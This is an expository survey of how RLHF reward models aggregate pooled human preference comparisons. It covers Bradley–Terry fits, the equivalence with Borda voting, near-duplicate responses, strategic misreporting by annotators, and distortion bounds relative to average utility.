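A natural test for disagreement is whether a single Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled shares. In a mixed population, a single model often doesn't fit, even if each person follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose half the people have scores of 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, and the other half have equal scores for all three, so they choose at random.

| Pair | People with scores 4, 2, 0 | People who guess | Pooled share |
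| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% |
| A over C | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% |

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. The first two shares have log-odds of 0.80 each, so the model requires 1.60 for A over C, or a share of 83%. The actual share is 74%, so no set of scores can fit all three shares.

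The poor fit doesn't show that people differ. Suppose every annotator concentrates on half of their comparisons, choosing according to the scores of 4, 2 and 0, and guesses on the rest. The pooled shares are again 69%, 69% and 74%, but everyone has the same tendencies, so all the variation is within each person.

Uneven attention across pairs can also produce these shares. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds for a pair as the difference in value, as judged after careful thought, multiplied by the attention the annotator gives that pair. (The model also allows for default tendencies, such as a habit of choosing whichever response comes first.) Suppose all annotators value A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, but examine A against C less effectively than the other pairs. If the attention multiplier is 0.80 for A against B and for B against C, but 0.53 for A against C,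 the shares match the table.

Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of shares exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Equal attention preserves this property, and uneven attention generally breaks it. A share near 50% is hard to interpret because the two responses may be close in value, or one may be much better for a reason annotators rarely notice, such as a subtle error in the other, fluent answer. Xing shows that ordinary comparison data can't separate value, attention and default tendencies without further restrictions.

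The condition fails in practice. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two language models, and found more cyclic variation than sampling error would explain. Xing treats this as the pattern that uneven attention predicts, but voters with different tastes could produce the same pattern, and so could differences between the prompts on which people compared the models. The finding is good evidence against a single score for each model but weak evidence for any particular explanation.

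A good fit cannot separate noise from disagreement either. Suppose the model gives A, B and C weights of 4, 2 and 1, where an option's weight is the exponential of its score. Suppose also that each person has a fixed ranking, generated by drawing the top option with probability proportional to its weight and then drawing the second from the remaining two in the same way. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It gives the ranking ABC to 38% of people, BAC to 23%, ACB to 19%, CAB to 10%, BCA to 6% and CBA to 5%. The pooled shares are 67% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 80% for A over C, which fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Everyone in this population chooses consistently, but 62% of them disagree with the ranking the scores imply, ABC, on at least one pair.

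### Assuming a fixed number of groups

Analysts can learn more by assuming the population consists of a few groups, each with its own scores. The usual model for choices from menus is the multinomial logit, in which people choose each option with probability proportional to its weight. With two options, it is the Bradley–Terry model.

Even with two equal groups, pairwise choice shares can be uninformative. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, construct three populations in which every pair splits 50–50. In the version below, option 3 always has weight 1.

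| Population | Weights of options 1 and 2 | Share choosing option 3 from all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone guesses | 1 and 1 | 33% |
| Groups differ on both options in the same direction | 9 and 9 in one half, 1/9 and 1/9 in the other | 44% |
| Groups differ in opposite directions | 9 and 1/9 in one half, 1/9 and 9 in the other | 10% |

Menus of three separate these populations. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that menus of two and three are always enough to recover both groups' weights, as long as each group is exactly half the population.

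When groups differ in size, menus of three may not be enough to tell two populations apart. In another of their constructions, all options except option 1 have a weight of 1 for everyone. In the first population, two-thirds of people give option 1 a weight of 4/9 and the remaining third give it 64. In the second, two-thirds give it a weight of 4 and the remaining third never choose it. Option 1 wins 53.3% of its pairwise comparisons and 44.4% of choices from menus of three in both populations, but the majority choose it over another option 31% of the time in the first population and 80% of the time in the second. The shares first differ with four options, at 40.4% and 38.1%, and reliably detecting a gap that small would take a few thousand answers to the four-option menu.

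Such exact coincidences are rare. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) shows that identification fails only for a negligible set of weights, although it leaves open the case in which the group sizes are also unknown. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) extends results of this kind to two Bradley–Terry groups. With enough options, pairwise comparisons alone are enough to identify the mixture for almost all parameter values. Five options, for example, give ten pairwise shares, while two sets of scores and one group size make nine unknowns. Identification also relies on the assumption that there are exactly two Bradley–Terry groups.

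Whole rankings contain more information than single choices. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) shows that rankings of three options do not always identify two Plackett–Luce groups, but rankings of four or more do. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) finds that less complete data can also identify two groups when there are four or more options. People's top three options are enough, as are their top two combined with pairwise comparisons, or single choices from menus of two, three and four options.

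These results recover the groups that the model assumes, and Zhao and colleagues warn that analysts must be very careful when interpreting the fitted parameters. A model with two components might correctly find that half the answers come from scores of 4, 2 and 0 and half from guessing, but the model would not show whether half the annotators guess or every annotator guesses half the time. The randomness within each component is also ambiguous, because a Plackett–Luce component could consist of people who each have their own fixed ranking.

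### Linking one person's answers

Linked answers remove some of this ambiguity without assumptions about groups. In Fishburn's example, asking one person about both a against b and c against d is enough to tell which population they come from. Chierichetti and colleagues describe a similar method by Oh and Shah, which collects several comparisons made with the same set of weights, uses some to infer which group produced the answers, and uses the rest to estimate that group's weights. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), Dutta and colleagues (2026) showed that data they call random binary choice paths uniquely identify the distribution of preferences.

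Separating noise from disagreement also requires linking each person's choices across different occasions. When a person ranks four responses in one sitting, the ranking shows only which preferences go together at that moment. If everyone ranks the responses only once, people with fixed rankings and people who redraw their ranking each day can produce the same collection of rankings.

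## Why a pooled reward behaves like a Borda vote

A Bradley–Terry fit turns pooled shares into a single ranking, even though the shares don't show who disagrees with whom. When no set of scores can match all the shares, the ranking depends on how the fit weighs errors on different pairs. Under idealised conditions, it is the same ranking a Borda vote would give.

Under the voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France, each voter ranks the options and gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. An option's average points per voter equal the sum of its pooled shares against all the other options, so the points can be counted without the full rankings. Dividing that sum by the number of other options gives the Borda score, which is the average probability that people prefer the option to another one.

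### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of Siththaranjan and colleagues assumes a fixed, finite list of options, unlimited comparisons with every pair equally likely to come up, and a fit that can give each option any score. The loss includes a small penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which keeps the scores finite even if some option never loses. Under these conditions, option a has a higher fitted score than option b exactly when a has a higher Borda score.

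The proof starts from the slope of the loss. Write p(a, c) for the pooled share choosing a over c, and r(a) for the fitted score of a. Changing r(a) affects only the pairs that contain a, and each of those pairs contributes the difference between its predicted and observed share. At the best fit these differences and the penalty must cancel, so for every option a,

Σ p(a, c) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) + λ · r(a),

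where both sums run over all options c other than a. (Here λ absorbs a constant.) The left-hand side is the number of Borda points that a earns per voter. The right-hand side is the number of points the fitted scores predict, plus a term from the penalty.

Now add one half to both sides. Since σ(0) is one half, this amounts to including a comparison of a with itself, and the right-hand side becomes G(r(a)), where

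G(t) = λ · t + Σ σ(t − r(c)),

with the sum now running over every option. The function G is the same for all options, and it always increases with t. A higher score therefore goes with more Borda points, and more Borda points with a higher score, which proves the theorem. The argument also works without the penalty, provided that a finite best fit exists.

This result depends little on having unlimited data. If a finite dataset contains the same number of comparisons for every pair, the fitted scores follow the Borda order of the shares in that dataset. More data only bring those shares closer to the population's.

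The equation that sets predicted wins equal to observed wins long predates reward modelling. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo and to independent rediscoveries by Bradley and Terry and by Lester Ford (1957). These earlier researchers all assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results on preference learning and Borda counts. Their own theorem extends these results to hidden context, so it covers pooled answers from people who want different things.

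If one set of scores generates all the shares, then of any two options, the one with the higher true score wins most of their direct comparisons and also has the higher Borda score. A majority vote on each pair would therefore give the same ranking as the Borda count. The choice of voting rule matters when no single set of scores can reproduce the shares.

### A majority favourite that loses

Suppose 55% of people rank the options A, B, C, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes an error. A earns two points from the 55% and none from the rest, for an average of 1.10. B earns one point from the 55% and two from the 45%, for an average of 1.45. C averages 0.45. B therefore wins the Borda vote, although a majority put A first.

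If every pair is compared equally often and A's score is set to zero, the Bradley–Terry fit gives B a score of 0.53 and C a score of −0.99.

| Pair | Share in the data | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The predicted shares add up to the right number of points for each option, as the proof requires. For example, A should win 0.37 + 0.73 = 1.10 comparisons. But every individual prediction is wrong, and the prediction for A over B has the wrong winner.

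The fit leaves that error in place because correcting it would make the other errors larger. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss is a constant plus the average misfit over all the compared pairs. They measure misfit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when a predicted share is correct and rises steeply when a confident prediction is wrong. The best-fitting scores that gave A its 55% against B would predict 76% for B over C, where the data have 100%. They would also raise the prediction for A over C to 79%, further from the true 55%. The total misfit would increase by about a quarter.

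Training a language model on these scores would magnify the gap. With the drift penalty β set to 0.1, a difference of 0.53 multiplies the odds of B over A by about 200.

### Which pairs people compare

The result depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare A with B more often than either with C, A's score rises relative to B's. The two scores are equal when the A–B pair is 4.5 times as common as each of the other pairs.

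At the threshold, A and B have equal scores, so they have equal predicted shares against C. C wins a total of 0.45 comparisons against them, so the fit must give it 22.5% against each. A's predicted share is then 77.5% against C, which is 22.5 points too high, and 50% against B, which is 5 points too low. These errors cancel when the A–B comparison has 4.5 times the weight of the A–C comparison. Above that ratio, A scores higher than B.

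In reward modelling, a language model usually generates the responses being compared. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for this case, with the two responses in each pair drawn independently from the same distribution. The fitted scores then follow a weighted Borda score, in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often the model generates it. In the 55/45 example, A overtakes B once C makes up less than 10% of the generated responses. Replacing the generator with one that rarely produces C could therefore reverse the ranking of A and B even if nobody's preferences changed.

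When some pairs are compared more often than others, the fitted scores need not follow any simple win rate. Suppose annotators compare A with C only one-eighth as often as they compare the other pairs. A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 72.5%, yet their fitted scores are equal. Most of B's wins come against C, which is seldom compared with A, and a Bradley–Terry fit adjusts for the strength of the alternatives each option is compared with. This adjustment is useful in sport, where teams play different schedules, but here it means that the comparison frequencies help determine which group's preferences prevail.

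Pukdee and colleagues' result shows that the schedule doesn't matter if some set of scores reproduces every share, because the misfit is then zero for every pair, whatever its weight. Sensitivity to the mix of pairs is therefore a sign that the model fits badly. One way to avoid this sensitivity is to estimate each pair's share separately and combine the shares with fixed weights. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards of language models, where the analyst can choose an equally weighted Borda score whatever pairs the voters saw. Leaderboards have few competitors and many votes, however, so the approach is harder to apply to individual responses.

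### Near-duplicate responses

Adding another version of an existing option also changes the mix of opponents. Suppose the majority is larger, with 70% ranking the options A, B, C and 30% ranking them B, C, A. A's Borda score is 0.70 and B's is 0.65, so A wins. Then add a paraphrase of C, which everyone ranks next to the original. A still wins 70% of its comparisons with each opponent, so its score stays at 0.70. But B now has two opponents that it always beats, so its score rises to 0.77 and it wins. With nine versions of C, B would win even if 90% of people ranked A first.

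In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that, under the standard regularised fit, adding a response similar to an existing one can change the fitted rewards by an amount that doesn't shrink as the two responses become more alike. Language models readily produce such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues point out that their output tends to cluster around a few ideas in many wordings. These paraphrases are harder to catch than exact copies, which are easy to remove.

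Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. A response and its paraphrase then share roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. If the two versions of C split C's original weight in the 70/30 example, A wins again. They prove that this weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates, assuming that small changes in a response produce only small changes in what people think of it. Whether that assumption holds depends on how distance is measured, because adding a single "not" can reverse a response's advice while leaving most of its wording intact.

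They also tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A small OpenAI language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A neural network trained in the usual way gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art had the highest average instead. The weighted version gave much the same rewards with and without the near-duplicates. The experiment used simulated annotators and deliberately distinct topics, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often duplicates cause problems in practice.

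### The incentive to misreport

People who understand how a Borda vote works can sometimes do better by lying. In the 55/45 example, the majority want A but get B. If they all claim to prefer C to B, B drops to 0.90 points, C rises to 1.00, and A wins with its original 1.10. They don't all need to lie, because A wins if just over 35% of the whole population switch their answers on that pair. Their answers don't look suspicious, because they still form a consistent ranking of A, C, B.

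If the minority responds by also claiming to prefer C to B, C earns 1.45 points and wins, even though everyone actually prefers B to C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive and cite the philosopher Michael Dummett's 1998 work on manipulating Borda counts. Other rules have a similar problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that any rule that can choose any of three or more options gives someone a reason to misreport in some situations, unless it makes one voter a dictator or relies on chance. But the Borda count makes the tactic easy to find, because moving a strong rival to last place always lowers its score.

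How much this matters depends on who gives the feedback. A paid contractor who sees isolated pairs of responses has little idea what other people will say and little stake in the outcome. An organised group of a chatbot's users could know more about what others will say and have more at stake, especially on political topics.

### The case for Borda and the majority-rule objection

Many voting theorists defend the Borda result in the 55/45 example, though it can look like a mistake. B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 45% of people. As Halpern and colleagues put it, the rule favours broad acceptability over narrow majorities.

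H. Peyton Young gave a more formal defence in 1974, showing that the Borda count is the only rule that meets four conditions. It treats all options alike, and with a single voter it picks that voter's favourite. If two separate groups each choose the same option, the combined group chooses it too. If voters split evenly on every pair of options, all the options tie.

The last condition, which Young called cancellation, is harder to accept when the source of the variation matters. It requires a three-way tie both when a population is split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A and when everyone is indifferent. Anyone who wants to treat these two populations differently has to reject cancellation.

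The Borda count's most famous defect is that it violates Kenneth Arrow's condition that a group's ranking of A against B depend only on how each person ranks those two. In the 55/45 example, A would beat B if C were not on the list. Eric Maskin defends Borda by arguing that Arrow's condition is too strict, because it excludes any evidence about how strongly people feel. His weaker condition lets the group's ranking also depend on how many options each person places between A and B. He proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition together with Arrow's other requirements, the standard axioms for majority rule, and a mild consistency condition.

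In the example, people who rank the options A, B, C place nothing between A and B, while people who prefer B to A place C between them. This is weak evidence that the minority care more, because it depends on what else is on the list. Replacing C with nine paraphrases of it would put nine options between B and A without strengthening anyone's feelings. Maskin's argument is therefore more persuasive for an election with a fixed list of candidates than for responses sampled from a language model. The Borda count also doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses, so its ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

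A more practical argument is that pooled data limits which voting rules can be applied. A scoring rule gives an option a fixed number of points for each position in a voter's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda and its rescaled versions are the only scoring rules whose ranking can be worked out from pairwise shares. Plurality voting, for example, counts only first choices. If one person ranks three options B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, nobody puts A first. If the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, one person does. Every pair splits evenly in both cases, so pairwise shares alone can't produce a plurality count.

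However, they can produce majority decisions, and these favour A. An option that beats every other in a direct majority vote is called a Condorcet winner. Many voting theorists hold that a Condorcet winner should always win, because any other choice would leave a majority preferring a different option. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes this objection to Borda using an example in which five people choose a colour. Three of them rank blue first, but red wins by seven points to six because everyone ranks red above green. Halpern and colleagues mention another complaint, that Borda can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

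Developers can move towards majority rule without changing the loss. If they take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, as many do, the data record only which option won. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise majority contests they win. In the 55/45 example, A wins two such contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. The same answers can therefore produce either winner, depending on a preprocessing step that developers may think of as noise removal. An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that machine-learning systems often implement voting rules in this way, without anyone examining the choice.

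The majority-rule objection assumes that 55% of people consistently rank A first. If everyone instead ranks the options A, B, C on 55% of occasions and B, C, A on the rest, the shares are the same but no majority loses to a minority. Each person leans slightly towards A over B and firmly prefers B to C. Choosing B overrides that slight lean in everyone, which is much easier to accept than overriding the settled first choice of more than half the population.

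### One pair per prompt and shared parameters

The theorem describes many people comparing every pair on a fixed list, but a typical preference dataset has two responses to each prompt and one person's choice between them. If the reward model could set each response's score separately, each prompt would be its own vote with a single voter. The model would score that person's chosen response higher, without combining different people's preferences.

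*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports a 2025 proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities and selects Condorcet winners when a single person labels each comparison. The proof does not answer the majority-rule objection, because with one label per pair, the recorded majority is just one person's choice, which may be the opposite of what most people would have chosen.

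A neural network combines preferences across people because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. In the simplest case, the network distinguishes responses only by kind, say detailed, brief or chatty, and can give each kind any score. Training then fits a Bradley–Terry model with three options, using the share of comparisons each kind wins against another, averaged over all the prompts and people for which the two were compared. If every pair of kinds is equally common, the theorem applies, and the network ranks the kinds by their Borda scores. But these averages also include differences between prompts, so a 55% share for detailed over brief could mean that 55% of people like detail or that 55% of questions call for it.

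A larger network can avoid some of this blurring by making finer distinctions, but it doesn't remove the need to choose between people's conflicting preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* divides a reward model's excess loss, compared with perfect knowledge of the shares, into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and the second comes from shares that no single set of scores can fit, such as those from a majority cycle. As the network's internal representation becomes more detailed, the first part falls, but more cycles can appear among the responses it now distinguishes. In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

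Shared parameters can also make a fitted reward violate Pareto optimality, the requirement that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option scores higher. The Borda count always meets this requirement, because anyone who ranks the less preferred option above some third option must rank the preferred one above it too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit can fail to meet it when rewards have to be a weighted sum of a response's features.

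The coordinates in their construction can stand for detail and warmth, measured relative to a plain response at (0, 0). The other two responses are at (1, 1) and (2, 1). Suppose 70% of people like detail and warmth equally, while 30% want less detail and don't care about warmth. The majority rank the responses from most to least detailed, and the minority rank them in reverse. Without restrictions on the scores, the best fit would space them evenly, about 0.58 apart. A reward of 0.58 times detail reproduces these scores exactly, so the fit gives warmth no weight, although 70% of people like it and nobody dislikes it.

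A response at (−0.1, 0.2) is slightly less detailed than the plain one and slightly warmer. The majority prefer it because the extra warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the minority prefer it because it has less detail. The reward model still scores it below the plain response. Ge and colleagues show that this reversal can persist even when the training data include the unanimous comparison, by making the two responses so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

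*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) attributes the failure to a limit on how large the rewards can be. The limit comes from disagreement: when people disagree about a comparison, a large reward difference in either direction produces a high loss. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, have the most influence on how the fit uses the limited range, and they can override a small difference that everyone agrees on.

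Making the reward more flexible doesn't guarantee that it respects unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still reverse them when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Each proof constructs a dataset for a given level of flexibility, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. They also find an idealised remedy for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, then under suitable assumptions the fit respects unanimity, though it can still go against a majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the fitting method and reports fewer violations of both requirements than the usual Bradley–Terry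 fit, but does not report eliminating them.

There is less direct evidence on neural networks. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained an ordinary preference model on synthetic comparisons of options along a line, where hidden context affected only the options at one end. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores and departed from average utility, as the theorem predicts. They recommend predicting a spread of scores for each option to reveal where this happens. The Paris experiment is closer to normal practice because each description appeared in a single comparison. The rewards still shifted when the researchers added duplicates. Something like a Borda count would produce this shift, but other ways of combining preferences are also sensitive to duplicates. It is still unclear how closely a large reward model follows the Borda order when it has one pair per prompt, though this probably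 depends on which responses the network treats as alike.

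## When a pooled reward matches average utility

A Borda vote does not account for how much people gain or lose. The usual benchmark that does is average utility, the mean of an option's utility across people, which makes sense only if one person's utility can be compared with another's. If people could report their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would recover this average, because the mean minimizes the squared error to the reports. Siththaranjan and colleagues use average utility as their standard and ask when a reward fitted to comparisons ranks the options in the same order.

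### Deviations with the same distribution

Their positive result, Theorem 3.2, concerns each option's deviation, which is its utility for a particular person on a particular occasion minus its average utility. The deviation includes both stable taste and momentary error. If the deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution, then under a mild extra condition the fitted scores rank the options by average utility.

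The proof compares two options' Borda scores. Suppose A has a higher average utility than B. Because their deviations have the same distribution, A differs from B only in its higher average when each is compared with a third option C, so A beats C at least as often as B does. A also wins more than half of its direct comparisons with B. A's Borda score is therefore higher, and so is its fitted score, because the fitted scores follow the Borda order. The theorem covers only the order of the fitted scores, not the gaps between them.

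Ordinary error may meet these conditions. When annotators misjudge responses because they are tired or distracted, the size of the error may have little to do with which response they are reading. But some responses are harder to judge than others. Suppose all annotators have the same stable utilities for three responses: 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C. Their errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 4 for A, a long technical answer, and 0.5 for the other two. A then wins 52% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, while B wins 87% with C. B's Borda score is 0.68 and A's is 0.56, so the fit ranks B first, although every annotator has a higher utility for A.

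Disagreement about particular options usually breaks the conditions. Some options divide people more than others, so their utilities have a wider or more lopsided spread. People's deviations from the average are also correlated across options, since someone who likes one brief answer will probably like another. Suppose the average utilities are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, and every deviation has a standard deviation of 1, but the deviations for B and C have a correlation of 0.99. Almost everyone then prefers B to C, and B beats C 92% of the time. A beats B only 53% of the time and C 58%, so the pooled reward ranks B first even though A has the highest average utility. A correlation shared equally by all pairs, as in Mosteller's version of Case V, would not cause this problem.

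### Majorities that agree with the average

Pooled training can depart from average utility even when no majority does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in Proposition 3.3 with three options:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

Majorities prefer A to B (60%), A to C (60%) and B to C (90%), which matches the order of average utility. But the fitted reward ranks B first because B's Borda score is 0.65 and A's is 0.60, even though A's average utility is more than twice B's.

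Proposition 3.5 shows how a Borda score loses information about intensity. Like average utility, the score is an average over people, but it first replaces each person's utility for an option with the option's percentile among all the options for that person. The 60% who value A at 10 prefer it to both alternatives, so each gives it the full score of 1. They would give it the same score if they valued it at 4 or at 1,000. If a person's utilities across options are roughly normally distributed, the curve that converts utility to percentile is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so very high and very low utilities count for less than they do in average utility.

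No other method of analysing the same comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this (Theorem 3.4) with two populations choosing between A, which everyone values at 0, and B. In the first population, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so its average utility is 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average utility is −1. If people always choose the option they value more, both populations split 50–50. Any procedure that receives only the comparisons must therefore rank A and B the same way in both populations, and that ranking will be wrong in at least one.

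### The college grant with numbers

In the college-admissions example, suppose mentioning the Pell Grant lowers utility by 1 for 80% of students and raises it by 10 for the other 20%, who need the information. Average utility then rises by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2. But if students always choose the answer that is better for them, they vote 80–20 against mentioning the grant. Theorem 3.2 doesn't apply because individual deviations from average utility are lopsided for the answer that mentions the grant and zero for the one that doesn't.

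Now suppose that students choose with logistic noise, so that someone who gains d from the mention votes for it with probability σ(d). The share in favour becomes 0.8 × σ(−1) + 0.2 × σ(10), or 41.5%. Noise moves the vote towards the average, but not enough to change the result. Dividing all the utilities by the same number greater than 1 makes the noise larger relative to them.

| Change in utility for the 80% and the 20% | Average change | Share in favour |
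| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 and +10, no noise | +1.2 | 20.0% |
| −1 and +10 | +1.2 | 41.5% |
| −0.5 and +5 | +0.6 | 50.1% |
| −0.1 and +1 | +0.12 | 52.6% |
| −0.01 and +0.1 | +0.012 | 50.3% |

When the utilities are a tenth of their original size, most votes favour the mention, which agrees with the average utility. Most students still prefer not to see it, but they vote against it only 52.5% of the time, while the students who need the information vote for it 73% of the time. The difference in consistency reflects how much more the minority has at stake.

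A pooled reward roughly matches average utility when utility differences are small, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero, with a slope of one quarter. If it were straight everywhere, the pooled share would be one half plus a quarter of the average utility difference, whatever the mix of people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares this with a simpler model in which each person votes for an option with probability equal to its utility, so that the number of votes estimates total utility without bias. The logistic curve flattens at the ends because nobody can vote for an option more than 100% of the time, even if they gain 10 from it, so the share understates large gains. More noise keeps everyone on the straight part, but it also pulls the share towards 50%, which makes a preference harder to detect. At the usual 95% confidence level, it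 takes about 1,400 answers to tell 52.6% from an even split, and about 100,000 for 50.3%.

Intensity can be inferred from noise here only because the noise has a known form that is the same for everyone. In the row with utilities of −0.1 and +1, if the high-income majority answered more carefully, with a tenth of the noise, they would vote like people who lose 1 with the original noise. The share in favour would fall from 52.6% to 36.1%, although nobody's utility had changed. If everyone instead voted against their own preference 10% of the time, whatever the stakes, the share would be 26%, even if the grant were worth 1,000 to the students who need it. An analyst who assumes equal logistic noise in effect measures each person's utility in units of that person's own inconsistency, so a careful person appears to care more.

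Even if the assumption is correct, pooled shares don't determine the average. A population in which every student loses 0.34 from the mention also produces a share of 41.5%, and its average is negative. Procaccia and colleagues extended the impossibility result to Bradley–Terry choosers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extended it to any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utility. With two or more types of people, learning the ranking by average utility requires some information about who gave which answer.

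### Symmetric disagreement

Pooled comparisons can reveal the order of average utilities if people's disagreement is symmetric. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) assume that any pattern of deviations from the average is as common as its mirror image. The option with the higher average utility then wins a majority of each pair's pooled comparisons, even if the deviations are correlated or are wider for some options than for others. In the example with the long technical answer, A had the highest average utility and won a majority against both rivals, but still lost the Borda vote. The standard fit can therefore get the order wrong even when disagreement is symmetric.

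Aouad and colleagues suggest changing the loss. Their sign estimator chooses the reward that ranks the preferred response first in as many comparisons as possible, rather than the one that best matches the observed shares. This means it follows the majority on each pair where it can. In a test on simulated annotators calibrated to real people, with no symmetry imposed, the standard fit disagreed with the population's average preferences in 12% of cases and the sign estimator in 8%.

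According to the paper, the standard fit recovers the direction of a weighted average of people's tastes, rather than their average utility, when utilities are weighted sums of features and the differences between compared responses are normally distributed. Each person's weight is the variance of their answers, so people who waver get more weight than people who are sure. The paper adds that people with the strongest preferences are ignored in the limit, but this seems to overstate the effect. With normally distributed differences, a person's weight falls only in inverse proportion to the size of their utilities, so their influence levels off instead of vanishing.

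Because σ levels off, pooling can favour an option that lowers average utility. If 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose a large amount, the pooled share in favour is at least 0.7 × σ(1), or 51.2%, however large the loss. The sign estimator is also wrong here, because it follows the same majority. Symmetry rules out populations like this one and the grant case, in which many people have a little at stake and a few have a lot.

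### Bounds on the lost utility

Since no method can always find the best option, Gölz and colleagues measure how bad the result can be. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it guarantees only half of it.

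Their assumptions are generous to the method. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, the number of comparisons is unlimited, and each person chooses A over B with probability σ(k · [u(A) − u(B)]), where k is the same for everyone and measures how reliably choices follow utility. They consider one prompt at a time, so the reward model doesn't have to generalise. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

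D(k) = (k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many options. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the distortion of a Borda vote, and so of RLHF without a drift penalty, is at most D(k) squared.

| k | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
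| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The population behind the lower bound is much like the grant case. Suppose an answer about the grant is worth 1 to the 20% of students who need it and 0 to everyone else, while any other answer is worth 0.1 to the 80% and 0 to the 20%. When k is 5, this is the row of the earlier table where the vote was almost tied. The grant answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, a ratio of 2.5. If there are many other answers, all interchangeable, the vote on every pair splits about evenly, so a method that uses only the vote shares can't identify the grant answer and will almost always choose one with an average utility of 0.08.

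The bound grows with k, so the worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably. When people always choose the option they value more, even the best voting rules have a distortion that grows with the number of options, and Borda's has no upper limit. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that utilities are linear in a set of features and obtains bounds for this setting that depend on the number of features instead of the number of options. Adding duplicate responses therefore doesn't change the guarantee.

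Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower bound exactly. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in the pooled comparisons, rather than fitting scores. Its guarantee comes from comparing that mix directly with the best one, so the curvature of the logistic function weakens the guarantee only once. The proof for Borda compares both the winner and the best option with all the others, so the curvature weakens its guarantee twice. Borda's true worst case is at least about k for large k, which is twice the optimum.

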